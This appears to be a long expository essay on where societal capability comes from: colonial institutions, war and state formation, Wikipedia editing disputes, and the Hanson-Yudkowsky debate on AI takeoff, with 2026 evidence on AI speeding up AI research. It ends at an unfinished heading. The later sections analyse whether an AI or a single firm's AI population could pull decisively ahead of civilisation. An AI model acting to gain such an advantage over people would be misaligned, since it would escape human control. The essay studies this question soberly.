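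Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, restate the results for 64 former colonies. The estimate works in three steps:

- Where mortality had been ten times higher, the modern country scored about 1.4 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10 for protection against the seizure of property.
- The natural logarithm of its income per person in 1995 was about 1.31 lower, which means it was 3.7 times poorer.
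- Dividing 1.31 by 1.40 gives 0.93 per point of protection, so each extra point multiplies income by about 2.5 (e^0.93). The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.9 to 5.6.

Albouy (2012), in *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development*, criticized the mortality figures. Only 28 of the 64 countries had a rate from within their own borders. The figures for seven countries, including Angola and Uganda, came from three rates for French troops in western Mali. One of those rates, 2,940 deaths per 1,000 men a year, was scaled up from a two-month yellow fever epidemic. The rates for 16 Latin American countries were based on the deaths of 19 bishops, multiplied by 4.25 to make them comparable with soldiers' deaths.

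Albouy also objected to mixing soldiers in barracks with soldiers on campaign, who had dirtier water and died of disease far more often. The data used campaign rates more often for countries that are poor today, which exaggerates the pattern. When he kept only the 28 countries and allowed for the source of each rate, the link between mortality and property protection fell by more than 40% and could no longer be distinguished from zero. The third step divides by the size of that link, so if the link might be zero, the effect of institutions could be almost any size.

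Acemoglu and colleagues replied that good evidence, including life insurance rates, existed for many of the countries Albouy had dropped. They also argued that "campaigns" often differed little from ordinary colonial soldiering. Their best answer was to cap mortality at 250 per 1,000, which a leading Victorian expert had given as the average for soldiers in West Africa. The cap made the link stronger, and they report that the link then survived even in Albouy's 28 countries. The cap is sensible, because a death rate of one in four would deter nearly any settler, so a higher rate would make little difference. Albouy had already complained that the cap removes much of the variation within Africa.

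A more basic difficulty is that colonisation changed who lived in a country as well as how they governed it. Truth on the Market's *And the 2024 Economics Nobel Goes to…* (2024) describes an objection by Edward Glaeser and colleagues that settler mortality is more closely related to education and skills than to institutions. This is the most damaging criticism for the question of what the same people would achieve under other rules. However, the original finding still holds without the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, where the population changed most.

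Recent reassessments disagree, partly because they test different things. *Testability of Instrumental Variables in Additive Nonlinear, Non-Constant Effects Models* (2024) could not reject settler mortality as a valid instrument, and *Distributional Instrumental Variable Method* (2025) estimated an effect close to the original. But better statistical methods can't correct errors in the underlying death rates.

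Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raise a problem for research that traces modern outcomes to the distant past. Neighbouring places resemble one another, so 64 countries provide much less evidence than 64 unrelated cases would. When Conley and Kelly simulated pairs of unrelated variables with this resemblance between neighbours, 38% passed a common significance test that only about 5% should pass. After they corrected for the problem in 30 published studies, only two results remained significant at the 5% level. They stress that an effect may still exist where the data are too weak to show it.

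### Why bad rules last

Many countries keep bad rules even though better ones could make them several times richer, partly because the people who gain from bad rules often have the power to keep them. Suppose a ruler takes 50 of the 100 his subjects produce each year. Independent courts would double production to 200 but end his power to take what he likes. His subjects could offer him 60 a year and still keep 140 instead of 50, but once he had given up his power, they would have no reason to go on paying. So he blocks the courts, just as Fearon's declining country fights because it can't trust a promise about next year.

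Acemoglu and Robinson have used this reasoning to explain why the rulers of Austria and Russia were slow to allow railways and factories in the early nineteenth century. Industry would have made their empires richer, but the rulers feared it would also bring revolution. In the 1830s, by contrast, Britain's Parliament could make slave owners a credible offer to accept abolition because it paid them up front. They received £20 million, and the enslaved people received nothing.

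Copying good rules may not be enough either, because a written rule works only if people expect others to follow it. Argentina modelled much of its 1853 constitution on the American one, but its army overthrew the government six times between 1930 and 1976. The Supreme Court recognised the new regime after the first coup. Judges have little reason to rule against a general if they expect soldiers and officials to ignore the ruling, and officers have less reason to refuse to join a coup if they expect judges to give way. If everybody expected the opposite, the same constitution would restrain them. Ostrom's design principles may work partly because users who make and monitor their own rules can see that their neighbours are following them.

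### How large the effects are

The strongest evidence is for the smallest monetary effects. Fehr and Gächter had the same people play with and without punishment, in both orders, so there is little doubt that the rule caused the change. But full cooperation in their game raises earnings by at most 60%, and punishment had raised them by only 10% to 20% by the last round. The effect also varied between cities, so no single figure describes what the rule is worth.

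Korea is convincing evidence that institutions in the broadest sense can make a country many times richer or poorer, but it doesn't show how much any one institution contributes. The settler-mortality study estimates that each additional point of property protection makes a country 2.5 times as rich, but this is the least reliable of the figures.

Compound growth helps reconcile the laboratory results with the Korean gap. A rule that raises annual growth by one percentage point doubles a country's income relative to its neighbour's in 70 years, but nobody would notice a one-point difference in a two-hour experiment.

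## Does conflict make societies more capable?

If good rules can make a country many times richer, war may have helped spread them, because badly organised states lost to better organised ones. No one can test this in a laboratory, so Peter Turchin and his colleagues first ran a simulation and later a statistical test.

### A simulated Old World

In 2013 Turchin, Thomas Currie, Edward Turner and Sergey Gavrilets built a simulation on a map of Africa and Eurasia divided into squares 100 kilometres wide. Each farming square began as a small independent state. Its people could acquire "ultrasocial" traits, which are norms and institutions, such as a trained bureaucracy, that hold large populations together but take resources to maintain. Squares lost these traits more easily than they gained them, so the traits would have stayed rare without war.

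States attacked their neighbours, and larger states with more ultrasocial traits were more likely to win, though mountains helped the defenders. The winner annexed the square it had attacked and sometimes replaced the local institutions with its own. Better weapons made this more likely. Large states could also break up, but ultrasocial traits reduced the risk. The advanced weapons, which represented chariots and cavalry, started in squares beside the Eurasian steppe and spread from there.

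The team then recorded where states of more than 100,000 square kilometres had existed between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation in how often large states held each area. A version without the spread of military technology accounted for only 16%.

That is a good fit for such simple rules. But in the simulation, institutions could spread between states only through war. Trade routes also ran along the edge of the steppe, so a simulation in which merchants carried institutions along them might have fitted well too.

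### Seventeen possible causes

The later test, *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), did include rival explanations. It used data on 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE, taken from Seshat, a databank of historical societies. It measured each society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchies and how specialised its government was, for example whether it had full-time judges.

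They compared 17 possible causes, including farm yields, irrigation, markets, class divisions, belief in gods who punish wrongdoing, and military technology. They tested more than 100,000 combinations of these to see which best predicted a society's condition a century later. Looking a century ahead helps to separate cause from effect. If states acquired more weapons only because they were large, knowing about their weapons would add little to a forecast that already included their current size.

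Only agriculture and warfare improved the forecasts consistently, and the spread of iron and cavalry had the strongest effect. The best equation for size was

next century's size = −0.24 + 1.2 × size − 0.04 × size² + 0.10 × farm yield + 0.00002 × years of farming + 0.16 × iron and cavalry

Size is measured in powers of ten, so 5 means about 100,000 people. When iron and cavalry have both arrived, their score rises from 0 to 2. This adds 0.32 to the size measure, which roughly doubles a society's population within a century (10^0.32 ≈ 2.1). Much of that gain carries over into the next century. For a society that had been steady at 100,000 people, the equation predicts about 210,000 after one century and 580,000 after three. This matches the historical record fairly well, since very large empires appeared in each major region of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did.

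The equations account for about 90% of the variation, but partly because large societies tend to stay large. Without the terms for a society's own past, the figure is between 58% and 71%. A link with warfare is also partly built into the scores for government and hierarchy, because the first counts professional soldiers and officers and the second counts military ranks. The measure of size has no such overlap, and iron and cavalry predicted it just as strongly.

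### Doubts about cause and coding

People invented mounted warfare only once, on the steppe north of the Black Sea. Turchin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the growth of empires elsewhere can't have caused the invention. But it also makes the regions of Eurasia more like one large experiment than separate ones, so anything else that spread at the same time could explain some of the growth of empires. Iron, for example, made better farm tools as well as better swords.

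Cases outside Eurasia support the theory a little. After the Spanish brought horses to North America, the Comanche came to dominate the southern Great Plains. In Hawaii, Kamehameha I united the islands soon after Western weapons became available. But a theory's supporters can usually find a few cases that fit it. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in Turchin's field and found that he was an author of more than a third of them. They also describe critics from archaeology and economics who doubt that patterns across societies establish causes.

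Researchers also disagree about the data. In 2019 members of the Seshat team reported in *Nature* that complex societies came before belief in moralising gods. Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods*, found that 61% of the data points on such gods were missing, and that the original analysis had treated these gaps as evidence that people did not believe in them. As Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos explain, using only the observed data reversed the result. The team retracted the 2019 article but reached much the same conclusions in a corrected analysis, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data*.

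Slingerland, Monroe and colleagues (2020) had already criticised how the Seshat team coded history as numbers. In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)*, they said it was unclear how much expert historians had been involved, and accused the team of "data pasting", or copying a judgement about one period into later ones. The team replied in *A New Era in the Study of Global History Is Born* that the critics had misunderstood or misrepresented its methods. Turchin objected in *they call it coding errors* that the critics counted every difference from their own database as Seshat's mistake.

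These disputes were about religion, which is harder to code than weapons. An iron sword can survive in the ground for 2,500 years, but beliefs leave evidence only if people write them down or build something because of them. So the warfare result is probably more reliable than the one about gods, but it would be much more convincing if historians outside the team recoded the weapons data and got the same result.

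The result, even if it is right, is only about the size and organisation of states. An empire with eight ranks of officials may be very good at collecting taxes but no better than its smaller neighbours at preventing famine. Turchin and colleagues did not measure health, living standards or invention as outcomes, so their test is much stronger evidence that war built states than that it made people better at solving problems.

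### Europe's rival states

Europe's history offers more direct evidence about invention. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argued that Europe benefited because no empire replaced Rome across most of the continent. Joel Mokyr has argued that rivalry between states protected people with unwelcome ideas, because they could find another patron or publisher across a border. The Inquisition convicted Galileo in 1633 and banned his books, but a Dutch firm printed his last major work in Leiden five years later. Columbus failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and eventually got his ships from Spain. When China's Ming court ended its great ocean voyages in the 1430s, the captains had no rival Chinese ruler to turn to.

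For this to work, ideas had to cross the borders too. In Patel's interview *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, Henrich points out that educated Europeans could all write to one another in Latin, and that monasteries belonged to orders whose members met and exchanged knowledge. Europe was a little like the partly connected groups that did best at combining remedies in Derex and Boyd's experiment, because its states could try different things and successful ideas could still spread between them.

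Henrich himself gives more weight to the family. In his account, the medieval Church broke up clans by forbidding marriage between cousins, which freed people to move to towns and learn trades from strangers. This helps him explain how England, with about 3 million people in 1500, could industrialise before Ming China, with at least 100 million. It also means political division is only one of several things that set Europe apart.

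Geography may explain some of the others. *Spread of the cycles* attributes China's early unity to a large core of fertile land in the north, whereas mountains and other barriers divide Europe's best farmland into separate areas. Europe's long coastline also made trade cheap, so the divided continent might have grown rich partly for reasons unrelated to rivalry.

Other divided regions did not industrialise first. India was divided into many states for much of its history. Henrich, who says he is no expert on India, suggests that caste held back innovation by keeping people out of work they would have been good at. Italy led Europe during the Renaissance and then fell behind, though it stayed divided from the sixth century to the nineteenth. Europe was thoroughly divided in 900, when few people would have picked it as the future centre of science. Song China is harder to classify. It produced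 movable type and gunpowder weapons while governing far more people than any European king, but it also had powerful enemies to the north.

Division seems to help when people and ideas can move between the rivals, but it seems to achieve little by itself. In Europe it was also extremely destructive. The Thirty Years' War of 1618–48 killed perhaps a fifth of the people of the Holy Roman Empire. Tilly counted about 500 more or less independent political units in Europe in 1500 and only about 25 in 1900.

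Much of the benefit didn't require fighting. Galileo needed a printer beyond the Inquisition's reach, and a peaceful border would also have given him one. The best counterargument is that the borders might not have lasted without wars, since alliances had to fight Louis XIV and Napoleon to stop either from dominating the continent. If so, war helped preserve the conditions for invention, but it doesn't follow that war itself made Europeans inventive.

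### Wikipedia's political opponents

Wikipedia's editors also fight, but over the content of encyclopedia articles, and the site records every change. In *The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds* (2017, published in a journal in 2019), Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues examined about 21,000 articles on American politics, 162,000 on social issues and 50,000 on science.

They scored each editor from −1 to +1 by how much text the person had added to articles about American liberalism or conservatism. People who contributed equally to both, or hardly wrote at all, scored close to 0. A team's polarisation was the variance of its members' scores, which distinguishes a team of opponents from a team of moderates even when both teams average 0. Two editors at −0.5 and two at +0.5 have a variance of 0.25, while four moderates at 0 have a variance of 0.

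A computer model graded the articles on a six-step scale, from "stub" to "featured article". In tests it gave the same grade as human editors 63% of the time and was within one step 91% of the time. More polarised teams had better articles in all three subjects, after allowing for things like length, number of edits and the editors' experience. A one-unit increase in polarisation multiplied the odds of a higher grade by nearly 19 for politics and by about 2 for the other two subjects.

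The figure of 19 is for a one-unit increase in variance, which is the whole distance from a team with identical scores to one split evenly between the two extremes. The variance among all editors of political articles was only 0.04, and an increase of that size would multiply the odds by about 1.12 (19^0.04), a modest improvement.

The political scores are also rough. They correlated at 0.35 with the party that editors named in a survey, based on just 28 people. Someone who edits articles about conservatives may be a critic of conservatives.

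The discussion pages give some idea of why opponents might write better articles. The most polarised third of teams covered a slightly narrower range of topics than the least polarised third, but their vocabulary was 23% more varied. Polarised teams argued more, but with less abuse. They also appealed more often to the site's rules, especially those requiring a neutral point of view and forbidding original research. One editor recalled a dispute over the word "refugee" that ended with legal arguments an impartial observer would accept.

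Wikipedia allows only one article on each subject, so opponents can't settle a dispute by each publishing their own version. Administrators can undo changes, lock a page or ban people. Balance between the sides also seems to matter. Editors described more bitter conflicts when one person challenged a like-minded group, and these conflicts often ended in bans.

But all the teams worked under the same rules, so the study can't show how they would have behaved without those rules. The editors also chose what to work on. People who can tolerate their opponents may be better editors, and a random mixture of liberals and conservatives might do worse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this. Their results are good evidence that political opponents can work well together on a shared text, but weaker evidence that adding opponents to a team would improve it.

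### What civil war and deadlock cost

In 1999 the economist Paul Collier estimated that a civil war reduces income per person by about 2.2% a year relative to what it would have been in peace. A 15-year war would therefore leave a country about 28% poorer (1 − 0.978^15). Stefano Costalli, Luigi Moretti and Costantino Pischedda later compared 20 countries at war with weighted averages of similar countries at peace, and estimated an average loss of 17.5% of income per person. Both estimates depend on guessing how a country would have done without the war, and countries on the way to civil war are often declining already.

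Much of the damage is to the connections between people. The World Bank estimated in 2017 that Syria had lost $226 billion of output in the first six years of its war, about four times its pre-war annual output. In the Bank's simulations, the breakdown of economic organisation cost about twenty times as much as the destruction of buildings and equipment. An undamaged bakery may still close because the miller has fled, the road is unsafe and nobody will lend the baker money for flour.

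The measured cost of political deadlock looks small by comparison. When American politicians failed to agree on a budget in the winter of 2018–19, part of the federal government closed for 35 days. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the permanent loss at $3 billion, or 0.02% of a year's output. That estimate doesn't include the value of whatever Congress might have decided if it had been able to agree.

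Poland shows how large that hidden harm can become. From 1652 a single member of its parliament could end a session and cancel everything the session had passed. Foreign governments bribed members to do so. In the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one parliament passed any laws. Parliament could not agree to pay for an army like those of Poland's neighbours, and in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took almost a third of the country's territory. A new constitution abolished the veto in 1791. Russia invaded the next year, and by 1795 the neighbours had taken the rest.

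### What makes a conflict useful

Prussia, which had helped to destroy Poland, lost about half its territory after Napoleon crushed its army in 1806. But the Prussian state survived, and the defeat allowed reformers to abolish serfdom, open the officer corps to commoners and found the University of Berlin, which universities elsewhere later imitated. Poland's reformers had also learned from defeat, but their state did not last long enough to benefit.

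In a war, the losing side's best ideas may die with the people who had them. Losing an argument on Wikipedia is much easier to recover from. The editor may have wasted an evening, but can come back the next day with a better source. The site also keeps the deleted text, so others can restore it if the editor turns out to have been right.

Opponents also need a shared standard for deciding who has won. Wikipedia's editors can disagree about a politician and still accept that a claim needs a source. The two sides in a civil war usually disagree about who has the right to settle the dispute, so neither can win by producing better evidence. A useful contest also has to end in a decision, even though the losers will dislike it. Poland's parliament protected the losers so well that nobody could win.

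Limited stakes make such decisions easier to accept, but conflict can also spread institutions when the stakes are unlimited. In Turchin's simulation, the winners of wars replaced the losers' institutions with their own. Conflict of that kind may build more organised societies over thousands of years, but it is a terrible method for any particular society to choose, because most of the improvement comes from removing societies that failed. Rivals that can copy one another's successes can improve without anyone being conquered.

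## Must an AI outdo one person or a whole civilisation?

People who disagree about AI takeoff often disagree about where a society's ability comes from. If it comes mainly from the cleverest members, a machine somewhat cleverer than any of them might soon be far ahead of everyone. But if it comes from what millions of people learn from one another, the machine would have to outdo them all together, while its rivals copied its successes. The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this on a blog in 2008 and in front of an audience in 2011.

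### Hanson's case for many small innovations

In his posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson imagined a company called UberTool, which makes tools for making better tools. It keeps its improvements secret until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan could work.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who saw by 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team demonstrated a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because a good tool depends on thousands of small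 insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use it.

He also listed conditions that stop a leader from getting far ahead. Rivals catch up more easily when information leaks and when everyone uses the same standards. A leader that buys inputs from other firms shares some of its gains with them.

Yudkowsky gave more weight to how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. A better mouse saves a programmer time but doesn't improve the programmer's brain. An AI that improves AI is improving the system that makes the next improvement, so Engelbart's failure is only weak evidence about such an AI.

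Hanson summed up his position after the 2011 debate in *Debating Yudkowsky*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepted that an AI with a powerful enough new insight into thinking in general might know more than the rest of the world combined within weeks. But he thought such insights were very rare. In his view, most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and an idea that helps with a wide range of tasks usually needs many smaller ones to support it. He expected superintelligent machines to owe their ability mainly to vast knowledge and computing power.

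Yudkowsky cited humans' complete dominance over chimpanzees as evidence that a better brain design can make an enormous difference. Hanson answered that the human advantage was culture. Language made it easier to pass on what people knew, and free hands gave them more use for it. Since culture brings only minor benefits until there is enough of it, a modest difference between two species could have led to a huge gap. People who came late to farming or industry could still gain a lot by copying the pioneers, but chimpanzees couldn't copy humans.

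Developments in AI have since given each of them some support. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and much of their progress has come from more data and computing power, as Hanson expected. But one general method of learning works for law, chemistry and programming. Systems that learned for themselves also overtook Cyc, a project whose staff entered knowledge by hand. Hanson had thought in 2011 that Cyc might simply not have enough knowledge yet.

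### Alice, Bob and the Manhattan Project

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in modern America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Other people's intelligence produced most of what Bob enjoys, and he also has phones and banks to help him coordinate with strangers. Grace infers that an AI with only one human's mental ability, and none of this inheritance, would achieve almost nothing.

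Even an AI that had the inheritance wouldn't multiply it. Someone twice as clever as anybody else can't buy technology that is twice as good, only a larger share of the technology everyone else uses. Grace's example is the Manhattan Project. Even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them, about 100,000 people worked for several years to build the atomic bomb. Anyone who expects a machine slightly cleverer than a person to produce even better weapons by itself is therefore wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

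That factor is too large, because most of those workers built and ran the plants that produced uranium and plutonium. Far fewer people did the physics. But quicker thinking wouldn't have shortened the project much, since the physicists would still have had to wait for the plants to produce the materials.

A more serious problem is that a developer could run many AIs at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many researchers a leading company's computers could replace. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million researchers, and Chan and colleagues put the range at 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that an AI as good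 as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. If so, the AI in Grace's comparison could be a large population from the start. Grace limits her argument to a small number of AIs and allows that a large group could make great progress.

### How much thinking does civilisation do?

Yudkowsky's reply is that civilisation is a less formidable competitor than it looks. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, starts by treating humanity as one big computer. Seven billion people each have about 100 billion neurons, with 1,000 times as many connections, each firing about 100 times a second. That comes to 7 × 10²⁵ operations a second, or roughly 10²⁶. He then gives reasons why very little of this goes into any one scientific problem:

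- People have to put their ideas into words, and listeners have to work them out again.
- Everyone spends years at school learning what other people already know.
- Most people aren't scientists, and most scientists work on something else.
- Scientists sleep and do paperwork, and even a scientist who is thinking hard about a problem doesn't use the whole brain for it.
- Bureaucracies throw away good ideas and set able people to work on minor questions.

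He doesn't put a number on each discount, but invented numbers show how quickly they compound. If one person in 100,000 works on improving AI, 10²⁶ falls to 10²¹. If those people spend a tenth of their time on the problem, use a tenth of their brains, and duplicate nine tenths of one another's work, the total falls to 10¹⁸, a hundred-millionth of the original figure. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity actually applies to such a problem.

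He also observes that von Neumann's brain was not much larger than average. Seven billion telepathic von Neumanns would presumably achieve far more than humanity does, so people must be using their brains inefficiently.

His other evidence is that adding scientists speeds up science very little, a pattern that Bloom and his colleagues later measured for the American economy. An extra decade seems to help much more. He admits that the sociology of science isn't his field, and that the explanation matters. Millions of AIs would face the same difficulty if research is slow because problems are getting harder or because each discovery depends on the one before, but they might avoid it if the cause is bureaucracy or old professors who won't change their minds.

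The calculation has two weaknesses. It counts only the thinking that people do now and leaves out the stored results of earlier thinking, which make up most of Bob's advantage over Alice. It also assumes that the work that keeps civilisation running contributes nothing to research. Yudkowsky expects Hanson to ask why AIs wouldn't also need to spend most of their time earning a living. He answers that an AI could do routine jobs with a small part of its computing power, whereas a person has to use a whole brain. But if many AIs competed for those jobs, the pay would fall. Yudkowsky replies that one AI might be well ahead of the others, but he and Hanson disagree about that too.

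### What an AI can inherit and copy

AIs don't have to rediscover what people already know. Language models have read far more of the written record than any person could, so they start out much more like Bob than like Alice. Grace concedes this, and her best guess is that AIs easily do better than people at drawing on humanity's stockpile of information and at coordinating. If so, they may be even better placed to compete with people than the usual argument about individual intelligence suggests. Accumulated culture may therefore explain why humans are powerful without protecting them for long.

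Grace still sees some obstacles. People learn some things by living among others, and those who own a factory can use knowledge that is built into its design but that nobody has written down. What a person can do also depends on money, legal rights and people who will listen. If companies own the AIs and keep the proceeds of their work, the AIs may gain little power from being useful. Civilisation also gets better tools as AI improves. For example, an AI artist would have been much faster than a human artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022 who used an image generator.

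Being able to copy skills may matter even more than reading. A company can copy a trained model as often as it likes, while a chess champion has no way to hand a pupil twenty years of practice. In Henrich's model of fishhook makers, this would reduce the loss in copying to zero, so a skill could survive with a single holder. But skills in that model improve through lucky variations, and perfect copies don't vary. A million identical copies would also tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote among them couldn't correct. A society of AIs therefore needs some other source of variety, such as different training or different assignments.

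Copying also affects whether a takeoff is local. Yudkowsky contrasts early humans with China. Early humans kept pulling further ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements couldn't cross to the other species. China's economy was growing by about 8% a year when Australia's was growing by 3%, because China could import knowledge that other countries had already produced.

AI projects could resemble either case. If their systems are so different that one can't use another's improvements, or if the leaders keep their methods secret, a small lead may grow. If the systems are similar and developers earn more by selling an innovation than by keeping it to themselves, everyone may advance together. Yudkowsky leaned towards a local takeoff, mainly because he expected an AI to gain so much from improving itself that other considerations would hardly matter. But he acknowledged that chess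 programs had improved faster once programmers shared their code, which made the alternative seem "not completely unthinkable" to him.

Even if Hanson is right that no project will pull far ahead of the others, ordinary people may not keep up. AIs could trade improvements with each other that nobody can install in a human brain. Yudkowsky compares humans in that situation to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment.

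### A plural explosion

Evans and colleagues argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working in changing combinations with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents, not from one machine making itself ever cleverer. An agent with a hard problem might split into copies, give each a different part and combine the results.

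They find a similar pattern inside individual models. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and the working of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B reads like a debate among several people who question and check one another. Nobody trained these models to do this. Models rewarded only for correct answers began to produce more of this debate, and experiments that encouraged it suggest that it helps explain the models' accuracy on hard problems.

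This supports the idea that argument improves reasoning, but it provides little evidence about whether a takeoff will be widely shared. All the voices in the debate come from one model, which one company may control. An intelligence explosion could come from a huge society of agents that a single firm runs in its own data centres, and that firm could still pull far ahead of everyone else.

The historical pattern is also a limited guide. Yudkowsky points out that people who invented farming or science couldn't use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. Joining more minds together was almost the only way to make a society more capable. AI developers can join more minds together and also build better ones.

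### A model of research

Economists often describe research with an equation like this:

progress = L^λ × A^φ

Here L is the amount of research labour and A is the level of technology. Progress is how much A rises in a year. The exponent λ measures how well researchers work in parallel. It is 1 if twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, and lower if they duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another. The exponent φ measures how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if they help, as better microscopes do, and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made.

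Suppose a company suddenly has 1,000 times as much research labour.

| λ | Increase in the speed of progress |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.75 | about 178 times |
| 0.5 | about 32 times |
| 0.25 | about 6 times |

The table helps explain how one machine might compete with a civilisation. If λ is 0.5, a million researchers make only 1,000 times as much progress as one. A single researcher who could think and experiment 1,000 times faster would then match all of them, because one mind doesn't duplicate its own work or wait for colleagues. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's remark that science gains more from time than from people. However, the comparison holds only if experiments speed up as much as thinking does, which is much more plausible for testing a short program than for growing a crop.

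AI research may be unusual because its product can do more of the research. Suppose AIs do all of it, and the amount of labour they supply is proportional to A. Leaving out a constant, L can be replaced by A:

progress = A^λ × A^φ = A^(λ + φ)

The growth rate is progress divided by A, or A^(λ + φ − 1), so it rises with A if λ + φ is greater than 1. For example, if λ is 0.8 and φ is 0.4, every doubling of A makes growth 15% faster (2^0.2). If λ is 0.5 and φ is 0.3, every doubling makes growth 13% slower (2^−0.2), so technology keeps improving but the explosion fades.

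Chan and colleagues use the same model, with estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made from the history of AI research. Averaged over three fields, λ is 1.40 and φ is −0.01. Their sum is 1.39, so each doubling of A takes about three quarters as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

These figures are very uncertain. In two of the three fields, the range of plausible estimates includes values at which growth would slow. A λ above 1 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their progress. The historical data constrain the ratio of λ to 1 − φ better than either number alone, because a faster-growing workforce and harder problems can produce the same record. If λ were 0.7 and the ratio stayed the same, growth would still accelerate, but progress would take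 about 32 months to become ten times as fast.

The estimates also come from years when developers were rapidly adding computing power, which may have produced some of the gains attributed to researchers in the model. If experiments need ever more computing power, AIs that write better software may still have to wait for new chips, which depend on much of the world economy. And if there is a tenth of the work that AIs can't do and people still have to do at their usual pace, research can speed up at most tenfold, however many AIs do the rest.

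Much of the dispute between Hanson and Yudkowsky fits into this model. Yudkowsky thinks λ is low for human scientists but needn't be for AIs. Hanson's main point is about whether projects share A, which the equation treats as a single quantity. If every project can use the same A, growth may be extremely fast without being local. If each project has its own, the one with the highest A may keep increasing its lead.

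### The record to late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model's "time horizon", which is how long people typically take over tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. The best model in March 2025 had a time horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested newer models on longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), they found that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months.

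The scale measures one person's work, so even a time horizon of a year wouldn't by itself show that an AI could replace a laboratory, let alone a civilisation. Models are also weaker at work that takes judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

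METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Training has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Training a model to choose a research direction is harder, because a good choice may take a long time to produce results. If models also misjudge which of their own ideas are good, a large population of models might produce far more ideas without making much better use of them.

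AIs already do much of the work at the companies that build them. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures that AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code by May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. The share of research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

METR then estimated that Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as before, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would be unsurprising. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports this estimate, along with METR's guess that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues infer from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the research model, that would be like having 1.7 times as many researchers if λ is 1, or about three times as many if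 λ is 0.5 (1.7² = 2.9). Either way, AI is adding the equivalent of a large research staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration.

OpenAI has published a different measure, pretraining loss. Before a model learns to answer questions, it learns to predict text, and its loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the text that actually comes next. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

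This steep fall may show AI speeding up AI research, but the forum writer gw (2026) gives a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. gw argues that OpenAI struggled for two years to train larger models, and that when it solved the problem, the gains from two years of ordinary human research arrived at once. If so, the steep fall should be a temporary catch-up, whereas a feedback loop should keep producing gains. A few months of data can't show which explanation is right.

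Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, shows that loss has been falling for Anthropic's models too, but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general measure of capability. Conversely, OpenAI's loss changed suddenly in 2026, but broader measures of capability didn't show the same change. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), researchers at METR suggest that models may differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

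### How widely developers share the gains

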